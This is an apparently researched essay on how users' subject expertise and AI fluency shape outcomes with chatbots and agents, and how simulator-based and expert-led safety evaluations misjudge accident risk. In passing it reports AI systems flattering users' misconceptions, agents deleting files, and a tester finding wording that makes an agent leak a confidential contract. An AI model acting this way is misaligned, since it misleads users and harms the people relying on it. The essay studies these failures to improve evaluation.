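Some evidence suggests that people who know more about a subject trust AI with less of it. Anthropic surveyed Claude users for its June index and linked about 9,700 responses to usage data. When estimating the share of their tasks that AI could do alone, people with at least 15 years of work experience gave figures about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year. Anthropic suggests that experienced workers have tacit knowledge that AI can't easily reproduce. They may also have different jobs from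 beginners, or be better at noticing when AI does a task badly.

OpenAI has published similar data on scientists. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. Within the same type of task, they did so more often when the request called for greater scientific expertise. They may check most carefully where their knowledge is most useful, or ChatGPT's first answers may be worse on such requests. Either way, a person without that expertise would find it harder to follow up.

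### Using an agent for the first time

AI fluency is harder to study, because companies can't easily observe it and people are poor judges of their own. One approach is to watch people who know chatbots well but have never used an agent. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) did this with 31 people, 20 of whom used generative AI daily or almost daily.

Participants used Manus and OpenAI's Operator, two commercial agents that can operate a web browser. During an hour-long video call, each person spent up to 20 minutes on each of two tasks, out of a possible three: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and working out how to spend $2,000 on their own development. The researchers had deliberately chosen simple tasks, and most participants completed theirs reasonably well.

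Even so, 14 of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, and many of those using Operator did not realise that anything had gone wrong. Operator often froze without an error message, and participants blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. Several kept rewording their prompts, which can help when a chatbot misunderstands a question but can't fix a frozen browser. They continued until the interviewer stepped in.

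Splitting tasks also caused trouble. Some participants thought they had to give the agent one step at a time, so their first message contained only the first step, and the agent treated it as the whole task. These participants had the right general idea but didn't know how much they needed to tell the agent.

Other participants were unsure how to intervene. One wanted a pause button for when the agent was "going off the rails", and another wanted a stop button. Manus accepts new instructions while it works, but some people missed the message that explained this, and others worried that typing anything would make it lose its progress. Several thought starting from scratch would be quicker than asking for corrections, so at least some first-time users think of restarting without being advised to.

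Participants still rated the agents well. On a standard usability questionnaire scored out of 100, the averages for each combination of task and agent ranged from 69 to 91. Shome and colleagues point out that the agents' novelty may have raised these ratings. A company that relied on such ratings would have learned little about the frozen browser.

This study had no comparison group of experienced agent users, so it can't show how much experience would have helped. Users couldn't have repaired Operator, but an experienced one might have recognised the freeze sooner and done the task another way. A clear error message would have helped everyone. OpenAI has since merged Operator into ChatGPT, so some of the faults may no longer exist.

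### AI experience against technical experience

Few studies measure several kinds of experience in the same people. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (Ma, Koedinger and Wu, 2026) followed 36 students in a graduate data science course in spring 2025. Their backgrounds ranged from computer science to music and journalism. They worked in Google Colab, a website for writing and running code that has Google's Gemini model built in. Before the course, students rated their technical experience, their experience with language models and their communication skills.

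The students first did short exercises in class, with about 15 minutes for each, using AI for some and not for others. Students with more technical experience did significantly better than the rest on the exercises without AI, but there was no significant gap on those with AI. The students then did four homework assignments, two weeks apart, in which everyone could use Gemini and take their time. On these, each additional point of technical experience was associated with a grade about 6 points higher.

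Experience with language models did not predict better grades. The estimated effect was about −3 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 2, so a small benefit is still possible. Students also rated their own experience, and someone who chats with a model every day may overestimate how well this prepares them for data analysis. Ma and colleagues make a similar point.

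A common error shows how the two kinds of knowledge work together. Gemini often wrote code that referred to nonexistent columns because it couldn't see the column names in the student's data. One technically experienced student looked at the data, found that the column was called "#total_players" and corrected the code. A less experienced student told Gemini not to use columns that don't exist, pasted in the error message and got the same error again. The student tried several variations and gave up on that question.

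Many students assumed that Gemini could see what was on their screen, even though the instructor had explained in a 90-minute demonstration before the first assignment that it couldn't see the data. One compared it unfavourably with Perplexity, another AI product, which the student believed could see the screen. The experienced student didn't need to know about this limitation of the tool to fix the problem. Being able to read the data was enough, and would have been enough with any other model.

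The researchers also logged what students did and had a model label about 7,300 of these events. Students with more technical experience used AI about as often as the others, but their AI-assisted coding steps succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 79% for less experienced students. After the demonstration, students wrote clearer prompts but still rarely asked Gemini to explain an error or criticise their results, even when this could have helped. They also had far more time for homework than for the class exercises, which may account for some of the improvement. The model's labels were right about 75% of the time in a sample checked by a researcher, so small differences in these data mean little.

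### When a model agrees with the mistake

The columns Gemini made up at least produced an error message. A fault is much harder to notice when the model supports what the user already believes. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts. Each student tried to improve two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a flattering chatbot and the other with a more corrective one. The researchers varied the order and did not tell the students how the chatbots differed.

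Both chatbots used GPT-4.1. A separate model was given the solutions, and it identified any misconceptions in the student's question and passed them to the chatbot. The flattering version was instructed to support these misconceptions. The other version was not, and it usually corrected the student. Students first wrote down their own theories about the faults, to give the chatbots something to agree or disagree with.

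With the corrective chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the improvement that fixing all the planted faults would have brought. With the flattering one they achieved 5%, which was not significantly different from no improvement. They voiced misconceptions and followed the chatbot's advice about equally often in both cases, so the difference came mainly from the quality of the advice. One student followed a suggestion based on a misconception and spent several exchanges trying to get the resulting code to run.

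Afterwards, 17 of the 24 students (71%) had not noticed the flattery. Twelve saw no difference between the chatbots, and five mentioned only other differences, such as formatting or tone. Students rated the two chatbots as similarly helpful and reliable. They sensed that their programs had improved less with the flattering chatbot, but many attributed any difference to how they had asked their questions. As in the Copilot study, users who blamed themselves had no reason to suspect the model.

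Experience with chatbots partly protected students from the effects of flattery. The researchers measured how confident students were in true and false statements about the task, on a scale from −100 to 100. Flattery lowered this score by about 22 points among students who used chatbots less, but by only about 4 points among frequent users. However, neither frequent use nor knowledge of machine learning predicted who would notice the flattery. Frequent users may have been more sceptical of chatbots without recognising that this one was flattering them. The comparison is tentative because the study had only 24 students, 15 of whom used chatbots daily.

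No experts took part, so the study doesn't show how they would have fared. One student said that wrong information is easy to recognise in a field you know well, which is plausible, but the study didn't test it. The corrective chatbot also had more information than an ordinary one, because it received a list of the student's misconceptions. The difference between 49% and 5% therefore shows how much damage flattery can do when conditions make that damage easier to detect, and the result for an ordinary chatbot might fall between the two.

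### Workplaces where novices gain the most

Research on customer service seems to point the other way. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers whose employer gave them an AI assistant at different times. The assistant helped them resolve 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

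In an earlier, 2023 version of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 34% gain for novice and low-skilled workers and minimal effects on the most skilled. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found signs that the assistant can hinder the best workers by disrupting the way they work.

These results are compatible with an advantage for experts, because novices can gain more from AI and still perform worse. Suppose a new support worker resolves two issues an hour and an experienced one resolves three. If the assistant makes the new worker 34% faster and doesn't change the experienced worker's speed, the new worker will still resolve only about 2.7 issues an hour. Anthropic's studies compare people who all use Claude, so they measure the gap between novices and experts who use AI but can't show how large it would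 have been without AI.

The assistant may also have supplied much of the experience that new workers lacked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found suggestive evidence that it spread the most able workers' practices to everyone else. A general agent such as Claude Code doesn't come with the habits of Ruth's best colleagues unless somebody has written them into an instruction file. The support workers also handled many similar problems for one company, which makes it easier for an assistant to learn what a good answer looks like.

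The length and difficulty of the task also matter. In the data science course, AI removed the significant gap in 15-minute exercises but not in assignments that took days. AI can help a novice past the first obstacle, such as not knowing how to write a line of code. In a longer task, the novice also has to decide what to do next and judge whether the last step worked. This contrast is only suggestive, because the exercises and assignments differed in other ways and the samples were small.

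Finally, the number of issues resolved per hour is an average, and safety often depends on rare events. A novice with an assistant could resolve more issues every day and still approve a refund to a fraudster once a year, and none of the productivity results rules this out.

### How much credit each kind of knowledge deserves

Domain expertise was associated with a difference of about 14 points in partial success in Claude Code, and six months' tenure with a difference of 3 to 5 points in Claude conversations. These figures are not directly comparable, so they don't establish that subject knowledge matters several times as much as familiarity with the tool. The first compares people at the bottom of a scale with those in the middle or at the top, while the second divides all users at an arbitrary date. The expertise rating is also higher for people who give precise instructions and ask for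 verification, which are partly skills in using AI.

The data science course offers a fairer comparison because it measured both kinds of experience in the same people, and only technical experience predicted their grades. This result and the small differences between occupations make it likely that subject knowledge accounts for most of the measured gap in success. Familiarity with the tool probably adds a few points at most, and survivorship could explain some or all of those. The evidence is too limited to divide the gap more exactly, and it comes largely from programming and data analysis.

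Preventing harm may depend more on knowledge of the tool, because subject knowledge doesn't teach users how to stop an agent or restore a file. In the invented invoice example, Daniel's agent makes a harmful mistake on 2% of tasks. He notices 30% of these mistakes and repairs half of those he notices. For simplicity, the example assumes that learning the subject would raise the share he notices to 80%, and learning the tool would raise the share he repairs to 90%.

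| What Daniel learns | Tasks that lead to harm, per thousand |
|---|---|
| Neither | 17 |
| The tool only | 14.6 |
| The subject only | 12 |
| Both | 5.6 |

Learning the tool alone would prevent 2.4 cases of harm per thousand tasks, and learning the subject alone would prevent 5. Learning both would prevent 11.4, 4 more than the two separate benefits combined. That extra benefit can't be credited to either kind of knowledge alone, because Daniel has to notice a fault before he can repair it. The results of a study that measures only one kind of experience will therefore depend on how much of the other kind its participants have.

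## The users that safety evaluations assume

Developers test an agent before release by having it carry out tasks and counting its failures. The count also depends on who writes the requests and who watches the work. If Ruth tests an agent on the invoice folder, she may stop it before any invoice disappears and record a success. Daniel may also record a success, because he reads the final message and doesn't open the folder. The developer wouldn't learn about the fault from either result.

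### Who plays the user

Evaluations differ in who or what takes the user's place.

| Who plays the user | How the evaluation works | How a novice's experience may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The model gets a complete request and works alone | Novices leave things out |
| A user simulator | A language model plays the user from a written role | Novices are less patient and less clear |
| Staff and early testers | People who know the product try it before release | Novices lack the testers' habits |
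| Expert question-writers | Specialists write questions for the model to answer | Novices don't know what to ask or how to judge the answer |
| Ordinary people | Recruits work with the model on a set task | Novices bring their own tasks and have more to lose |

Tests without a user are common because they are cheap and easy to repeat. In *Identification of quality and safety concerns in AI chatbot responses*, researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot 30 questions about medical sedation. They used identical wording each time, asked no follow-up questions and kept only the first answer, to "simulate typical real-world patient interactions". Some patients do stop after one answer, but they choose their own words and may omit something the answer depends on.

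An evaluation that leaves out the user may understate the risk in Daniel's sessions and overstate it in Ruth's. Its complete request makes faults less likely than they would be in a novice's session. But nobody stops the agent or restores a file, so the evaluator also counts faults that Ruth would have caught.

An evaluation that uses a user simulator includes a conversation but no real user. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) describes a tool that asks patients about their symptoms and recommends how urgently they should seek care. GPT-5.2 ran the tool, played the patient and judged the results. People also rated some of the output, which is a useful safeguard. But if real patients describe chest pain in ways GPT-5.2 never would, the simulated conversations won't show whether the tool understands them.

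Staff and early testers are real people, but they tend to resemble Ruth. Anthropic's employees, for instance, couldn't at first reproduce the faults that customers were reporting in Claude Code. Experts who write test questions have a subtler influence, because although the model answers without their help, the questions already contain the right technical terms and the relevant facts, which a novice might not know to include.

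*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran extended pre-release trials with novices when it evaluated Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. The models gave novices notable help with acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The trials measured whether novices could cause harm with the model's help, but not whether they would suffer an accident.

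### Misuse and accidents call for different users

Assuming that the user is skilled is a cautious choice when testing for misuse. A skilled person gets more out of a model than most would-be attackers could, so the test is more likely to exaggerate the danger than to miss it. The same assumption is risky when testing for accidents, because skilled users avoid, notice and repair faults that would harm other people.

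Suppose a security specialist tests the agent in Ruth and Daniel's office and finds a wording that makes it send a confidential contract to an outsider. Few people would have found that wording, but the office is right to worry, since one attacker is enough. The specialist then asks the agent to tidy the invoice folder, writing a precise instruction out of habit and working on a copy. Nothing goes wrong, and the office learns very little about what will happen when Daniel uses the agent.

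Testing only novices would create the opposite problem. The office would get a realistic picture of accidents but might conclude that the agent is hard to misuse, because none of the novices found the right wording. Testing only one type of user cannot give a cautious estimate of both risks, so a safety score means little unless the evaluator states which risk it concerns and who the users were.

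Even in tests for misuse, using a skilled tester doesn't guarantee that the evaluation measures the worst case. Attackers may have more time than the tester, or use several models together. But a developer who treats every user as an expert attacker may block requests that are harmless from almost everyone.

### What happens when people replace simulators

Two research groups have compared simulated customers with real people on tau-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. In its 165 tasks, an agent for an airline or online shop can look up and change bookings or orders, but must follow the company's policies. A language model normally plays the customer from a written instruction, and a program then checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state.

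In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in place of a simulator. Three people attempted each task. The researchers also ran the tasks with 31 simulators, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. Most of the general-purpose simulators produced higher success rates, up to 77.8%, which is 14.2 percentage points too high. A developer who relied on the simulator with the highest rate would expect the agent to fail 22.2% of the time, when it failed 36.4% of the time with people, and so would underestimate failures by about two fifths.

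Zhou and colleagues attribute the inflation to simulators that are too cooperative. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were three words or shorter, compared with 29% of people's messages, and it was polite about three times as often. Simulators also tended to supply all the details at the start. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. GPT-4o gave a name and postcode in full sentences, mentioned that it had no order number, confirmed the return and finished in three turns. The person took eight turns, typed in fragments, and could only answer "I am not sure" when asked which order it was.

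The simulators also reacted differently from people when something went wrong. In one airline task, the agent opened the wrong booking, and the person bluntly repeated that it was the wrong reservation. GPT-4o, simulating the customer in the same task, apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a booking that the agent had just said was for a different trip. A real customer who did this would pay for bags on the wrong flight.

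Making simulators more realistic is difficult. Zhou and colleagues scored simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely their behaviour, results and ratings of the agent matched people's. The best simulator scored 76, whereas groups of people scored about 93 when compared with each other. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. The researchers also told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but also far too hesitant, and its overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

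Four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate users or sound human made the agent score lower than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues think this happened because the models struggled to follow their roles. One sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. A lower score therefore doesn't prove that a test is more realistic.

People also disagreed with the automatic database check. They rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and a third of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check misses much of what users care about. It may also fail acceptable solutions, and other researchers have found errors in some of the tasks. But customer satisfaction isn't enough to show that an agent is safe, because customers can't see the database. Some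 satisfied customers may have left with the wrong item on order, which would be an invisible failure of the kind Potts and Sudhof describe.

The true inflation could be larger than 14.2 points. Zhou and colleagues used an AI judge to keep only the conversations in which the participant seemed to have played the role with reasonable effort. That makes sense for a controlled comparison, but companies can't screen out careless customers. The inflation could also be smaller, because role-players have to keep looking up details that real customers would know, which may make them worse at the task than they would be with their own orders.

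### Who the simulators fail to represent

The second study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person did four of 18 online-shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers had already run each task five times with a simulated customer and sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty, from those where the agent succeeded every time to those where it always failed.

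The simulations overstated success on moderately hard tasks and understated it on the hardest ones. Simulated customers succeeded on 60% of the moderately hard tasks, while American participants succeeded on 39.0%. On the hardest tasks, simulated customers always failed, but American participants succeeded 30.8% of the time.

Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator. When a simulated customer has failed all five times, people can only do as well or better. Some tasks will also be in the hardest group by chance. Chance is a much weaker explanation for the moderately hard tasks, because people's success rate there was below both the simulated rate and their own average of 45.2%.

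The results also varied with participants' dialect. The success rate was 50.6% for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 of the Black speakers were in that age group. The simulated customers averaged 50% because the researchers chose equal numbers of tasks at each level. That average is within one point of the white speakers' overall rate but more than 10 points above the Black speakers'.

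The dialect gap remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, task difficulty, and AI experience and use. Inexperience with AI is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, and practice alone may not close the gap. Young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria had success rates between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

Simulators can also lead developers to fix the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators, and the agent alone for 24% and 49%, respectively. A developer who studies only simulated failures will see an agent that makes mistakes while carrying out clear requests. With real customers, the more common problem is an incomplete request or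 a misunderstanding by the customer. Blaming the customer is debatable, though, because the agent might have prevented the failure by asking one more question.

The two studies give different impressions of how easily prompting can fix a simulator. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be less polite, its results came closer to those of some groups it had represented badly. The broader instructions that Zhou and colleagues tried made the match worse. A developer can probably correct one known quirk with a prompt and still not have a realistic customer.

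Neither study compares experienced agent users with novices, and both concern customer service in English. They show that simulators are easier to deal with than people. Simulators still differ from experts, since an expert like Ruth would have objected to the bags on the wrong booking. The typical simulator combines an expert's clear and complete requests with a novice's willingness to go along with mistakes. It may therefore understate how often faults occur and fail to show how often a good user would catch them.

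### When simulators break their own rules

A simulated customer doesn't need to resemble a person for every purpose, but it should at least follow the test's instructions. Jain and Sandhu (2026) checked this in *UserProxyBench*, using seven simulators on 375 tasks from telecoms, airlines, retail and banking, with GPT-5.5 as the agent throughout. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which model played the customer. That 15.2-point difference could easily decide which of two competing agents looks safer if their developers use different simulators.

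In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulated customer broke at least one of its instructions. Usually it gave information before the agent asked, when it had been told to wait. One customer opened with a name and phone number, so the agent no longer had to identify the customer.

When customers disclosed information early, the success rate was only about 4 points lower on average. But in successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the customer had disclosed too much. A developer would see the same score even though the agent had done less of the work the test was meant to check. The score doesn't show whether the agent would have asked for missing details, which the developer needs to know because a customer like Daniel may not mention that two suppliers share an invoice number.

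Another simulated customer said it was turning off a phone's airplane mode but never did, and the agent still passed the task. People also sometimes think they have changed a setting when they haven't, so this could have been a realistic test of whether the agent checks. But the simulated customer's error was accidental, and the score doesn't show that it happened.

Jain and Sandhu measured how well a simulator followed the test's instructions, not how closely it resembled real people, so one that followed them perfectly could still be far too polite. Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote and applied the criteria, so its misreadings could affect both steps. One author checked a sample of the criteria and judgements, but nobody else did.

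### Medical advice that gets lost on the way

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a large University of Oxford trial published in Nature Medicine, shows how much results can change when a test includes ordinary people as users. The participants were 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each read one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache. They had to list the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

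The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The models are chatbots, not agents, but the user still has to act on the result.

| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
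|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer when it had the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but the people who used them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did significantly better than these users, with about 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, and their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

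The table separates two losses. The first occurred because participants didn't tell the model everything, or because the model misunderstood them. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In nine of those, the participant never mentioned any more symptoms. The second loss occurred because many participants left a relevant condition out of their answer after the model had mentioned it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were correct. Participants' final lists were hardly more accurate, so participants weren't good at picking out the correct suggestions.

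In terms of the invoice example, the first loss makes faults more frequent, and the second reduces the share of them that users notice. Giving the model more medical knowledge would not directly fix either loss. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Someone with no medical training would have had little reason to doubt the advice to lie down.

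Part of the fall from 95% may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it contained at least one relevant condition, which favours longer lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. They were also paid £2.25 to act out a scenario and weren't ill. People with a real headache would probably try harder, although fear might make them worse at describing it. Neither problem explains why the control group did better, since it had the same scoring and pay.

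Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. The researchers selected medical exam questions that matched the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on these questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated patients, which named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Simulated patients and people had trouble naming conditions in different scenarios, so a developer couldn't correct the simulated results by subtracting a fixed amount.

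### Have newer models closed the gap?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. They expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but are unsure whether people using those models will benefit.

A later study suggests that a chatbot can avoid much of the first loss by asking questions. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) studied 13,917 people who described their own symptoms to a Google chatbot in the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. One version, Gemini 2.0 Flash with little special instruction, let the user lead the conversation. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

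The four interviewing versions were 27.6% more accurate on average than the user-led one. The two that worked through standard medical questions included the right diagnosis in their top five 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the two that chose their own questions. Clinicians compared the lists with the diagnosis that participants said a health professional had given them. Users of the interviewing versions didn't need to know which symptoms mattered, because the chatbot asked about them.

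The study doesn't show whether people now make better decisions, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what the user concluded from it. The user still has to choose from a list of five. At that step, participants in the Oxford trial dropped about half of the relevant conditions the models had mentioned. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also an old model now.

Newer products can also fail before the user has to choose. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, in which the service underestimated more than half of the emergencies and recommended an appointment within 24 to 48 hours. When the description mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, the advice on borderline cases changed significantly, mostly towards less urgent care. The test used written cases, not patients, so it can't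 show what people would have done with the advice. But a worried person might well mention that their partner thinks it's nothing, and an evaluator whose cases include only medical details would miss this effect.

More direct evidence may come from a trial whose registration appears on the website Syfrah. It randomly assigns laypeople to use DeepSeek or a search engine, then compares their diagnoses and decisions with those of the model alone and of doctors. Until such trials cover current models, the Oxford figures are better read as evidence that the gap can be very large than as an estimate of its size today.

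### Novices in the laboratory

Research on biological misuse has found the same gap, but here evaluators hope that novices will fail, so a model's high score on expert questions is a reason for alarm. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such scores translate into practical skill. In summer 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. The tasks resembled the steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

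The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet but no language models. Only four people in the first group (5.2%) and five in the second (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The group with models did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although this could have been chance. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

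Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for why these results differ from the models' high scores on biology tests. One is that the tests exaggerate what novices can get from a model. Specialists write the questions in technical language, and they can also recognise a wrong answer and ask a sensible follow-up, which novices often can't. Much laboratory skill is also tacit knowledge, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what a written explanation leaves out.

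The other reading is that participants didn't use the models as well as they could have. All of them had four hours of training in using language models, but 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture. A photograph of a dish of cells might have given the model more information than a description. If so, the trial underestimates what novices more skilled at using AI could achieve.

If novices lack domain expertise, they will need a long time to acquire it, and models that answer expert questions well may pose less immediate danger than their scores suggest. If they mainly lack AI fluency, a few months of practice or a better product could remove the barrier. In the trial, people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. This suggests that more of the same use wouldn't have helped, but it doesn't rule out that better use would have. Hong and colleagues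 think a lack of expertise and a lack of AI fluency could each be part of the explanation.

The trial was also too small to rule out a meaningful benefit. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 had no dramatic effect, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

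### Novices at the keyboard

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger benefit on biology tasks that people could do entirely on a computer. They recruited 57 novices, 10 without a science background and 47 with scientific and programming knowledge. Participants answered difficult questions about viruses and laboratory methods, or wrote programs for biological problems, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Some could use several leading models, while others had only the internet.

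Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On three of the four tests with results from experts working without AI, novices with models did better than the experts. However, the ten people without a science background answered most of the written questions, so the result depends on fewer people than the number of answers suggests. Some participants had also tested language models before, so they weren't novices at using AI.

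The models often did better without the novices. On a test of molecular biology, the models alone scored 49.2% and novices using them scored 25.3%. On another set of laboratory questions, the models alone scored 60.5% and novices using them 42.2%. As in the Oxford trial, people using the models missed some answers that the models could give on their own. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone 21.1%. A few participants had found some of these questions online, so this result should be treated with caution, but it suggests that a model's score alone isn't always an upper limit on what a person could do with it.

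Zhang and colleagues also found that people who deferred more to the models tended to get better results. Deferring makes sense when the model knows far more than the user and the answer is just text, but it would be dangerous to advise people who supervise agents to do the same. Someone who has learned from such tasks that arguing with the model lowers their score may be slower to intervene when an agent starts deleting invoices.

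The two biology studies used models from about the same time, so their results most likely differed because the tasks did. A novice working on a computer can submit what the model wrote, but one in a laboratory has to carry out the instructions by hand and notice when the cells look wrong. To judge how much a user's skill matters, evaluators therefore have to consider how much of the work the user still does. If an agent can complete a harmful digital task alone, a novice attacker has few opportunities to make a mistake. Novice users also have little time to catch the mistakes an agent makes when working alone.

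### How the mix of users changes the result

A short calculation shows how far the choice of users can distort an estimate of accidents. As in the invoice example, *f* is the rate of harmful faults, *n* the share that the user notices in time and *r* the share of those that the user repairs. Different groups of users also attempt different tasks. For each type of task, let *s* be the share of a group's requests that are of that type. The group's rate of unrepaired harm, *H*, is then the sum over all types of task of

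*s* × *f* × (1 − *n* × *r*)

Now let *v* be a group's share of the users in the evaluation and *w* its share of the users in real life. The evaluation overstates reliability by the sum over all groups of

(*w* − *v*) × *H*

A simulator is the extreme case, because it makes up all the users in the evaluation and none in real life. If every failed task in the study by Zhou and colleagues counts as harm, *H* is 22.2% for the simulator with the fewest failures and 36.4% for people. The formula then gives 36.4 − 22.2 = 14.2 points, as before.

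The following numbers, for a mix of people, are invented. Experts here know both the tool and the subject, and novices know neither. For simplicity, each group has only one type of task.

| Group | *f* | *n* | *r* | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 80% | 80% | 7.2% |
| Novices | 25% | 20% | 50% | 22.5% |

The agent commits faults almost as often for experts as for novices, but novices suffer about three times as much harm because they repair only a tenth of the faults. If experts make up 90% of the people who test the agent but only 30% of the people who later use it, the developer will find that 91.3% of tasks end without unrepaired harm. The true figure is 82.1%, so the evaluation overstates reliability by 9.2 points.

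The sign can change if experts attempt harder tasks, as they do in the data from WildChat and Claude Code. Suppose their *f* rises to 70%. They still repair 64% of the faults, but their *H* is now 25.2%, slightly higher than the novices'. An evaluation with too many experts would then make the agent look less reliable than it is. With these numbers, the sign changes when the experts' *f* exceeds 62.5%.

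This reversal happens only if experts bring their hard tasks to the evaluation. Often the evaluator gives everyone the same ordinary tasks instead. The formula then doesn't apply directly, because the experts' *H* differs between the test and real life, but the comparison is still easy to make.

| Experts' tasks | Reliability in the evaluation | Reliability in real life | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
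| Ordinary in both | 91.3% | 82.1% | 9.2 points |
| Hard in both | 75.1% | 76.7% | −1.6 points |
| Ordinary in the evaluation, hard in real life | 91.3% | 76.7% | 14.6 points |

The last row is the most worrying because the evaluator has chosen unusually capable users and given them unusually easy work. Having staff try out an agent on standard tasks before release could come close to this.

None of the studies measures *n* and *r* for both experts and novices, so nobody can yet put real numbers into the table. Novices succeed less often in the Claude Code data, but the data don't include how many harmful faults they miss. It's therefore impossible to tell how much existing evaluations overstate reliability, or whether some understate it. Even a measured average would be of limited use to Daniel, because his risk is 22.5% in every row, including the one where the evaluation understates the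 agent's reliability.

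## When experienced users are not protected

The calculations so far use a fixed chance that an expert will notice and repair a fault. In practice, that chance depends on how closely the expert supervises the agent, which changes with experience. After a year with an agent, a user like Ruth may know more but look at the screen less often.

### More freedom, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contains the best data on this change. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can turn on full auto-approval and let it work without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also became more common. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. (A turn lasts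 from the moment Claude starts working until it stops.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and interrupt it when something goes wrong. If this is right, Ruth no longer spends her attention on requests to list files, so she has more left for deletions.

The same figures could also reflect growing complacency. Auto-approval removes a check from every action, and even experienced users leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. They interrupt nearly twice the share of turns that new users do, which The Decoder understated when it concluded that they "don't intervene much more often." But counting by turn may make supervision look better than it is, because an unattended turn can contain many more actions. If the average turn grew from five actions to 12, interruptions would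 fall from 1 to 0.75 per hundred actions. The interruption rate may also leave out new users' refusals of permission requests, which are interventions too.

People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to danger. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a risky action was not among the five most common reasons, although some of the corrections may have prevented risky actions.

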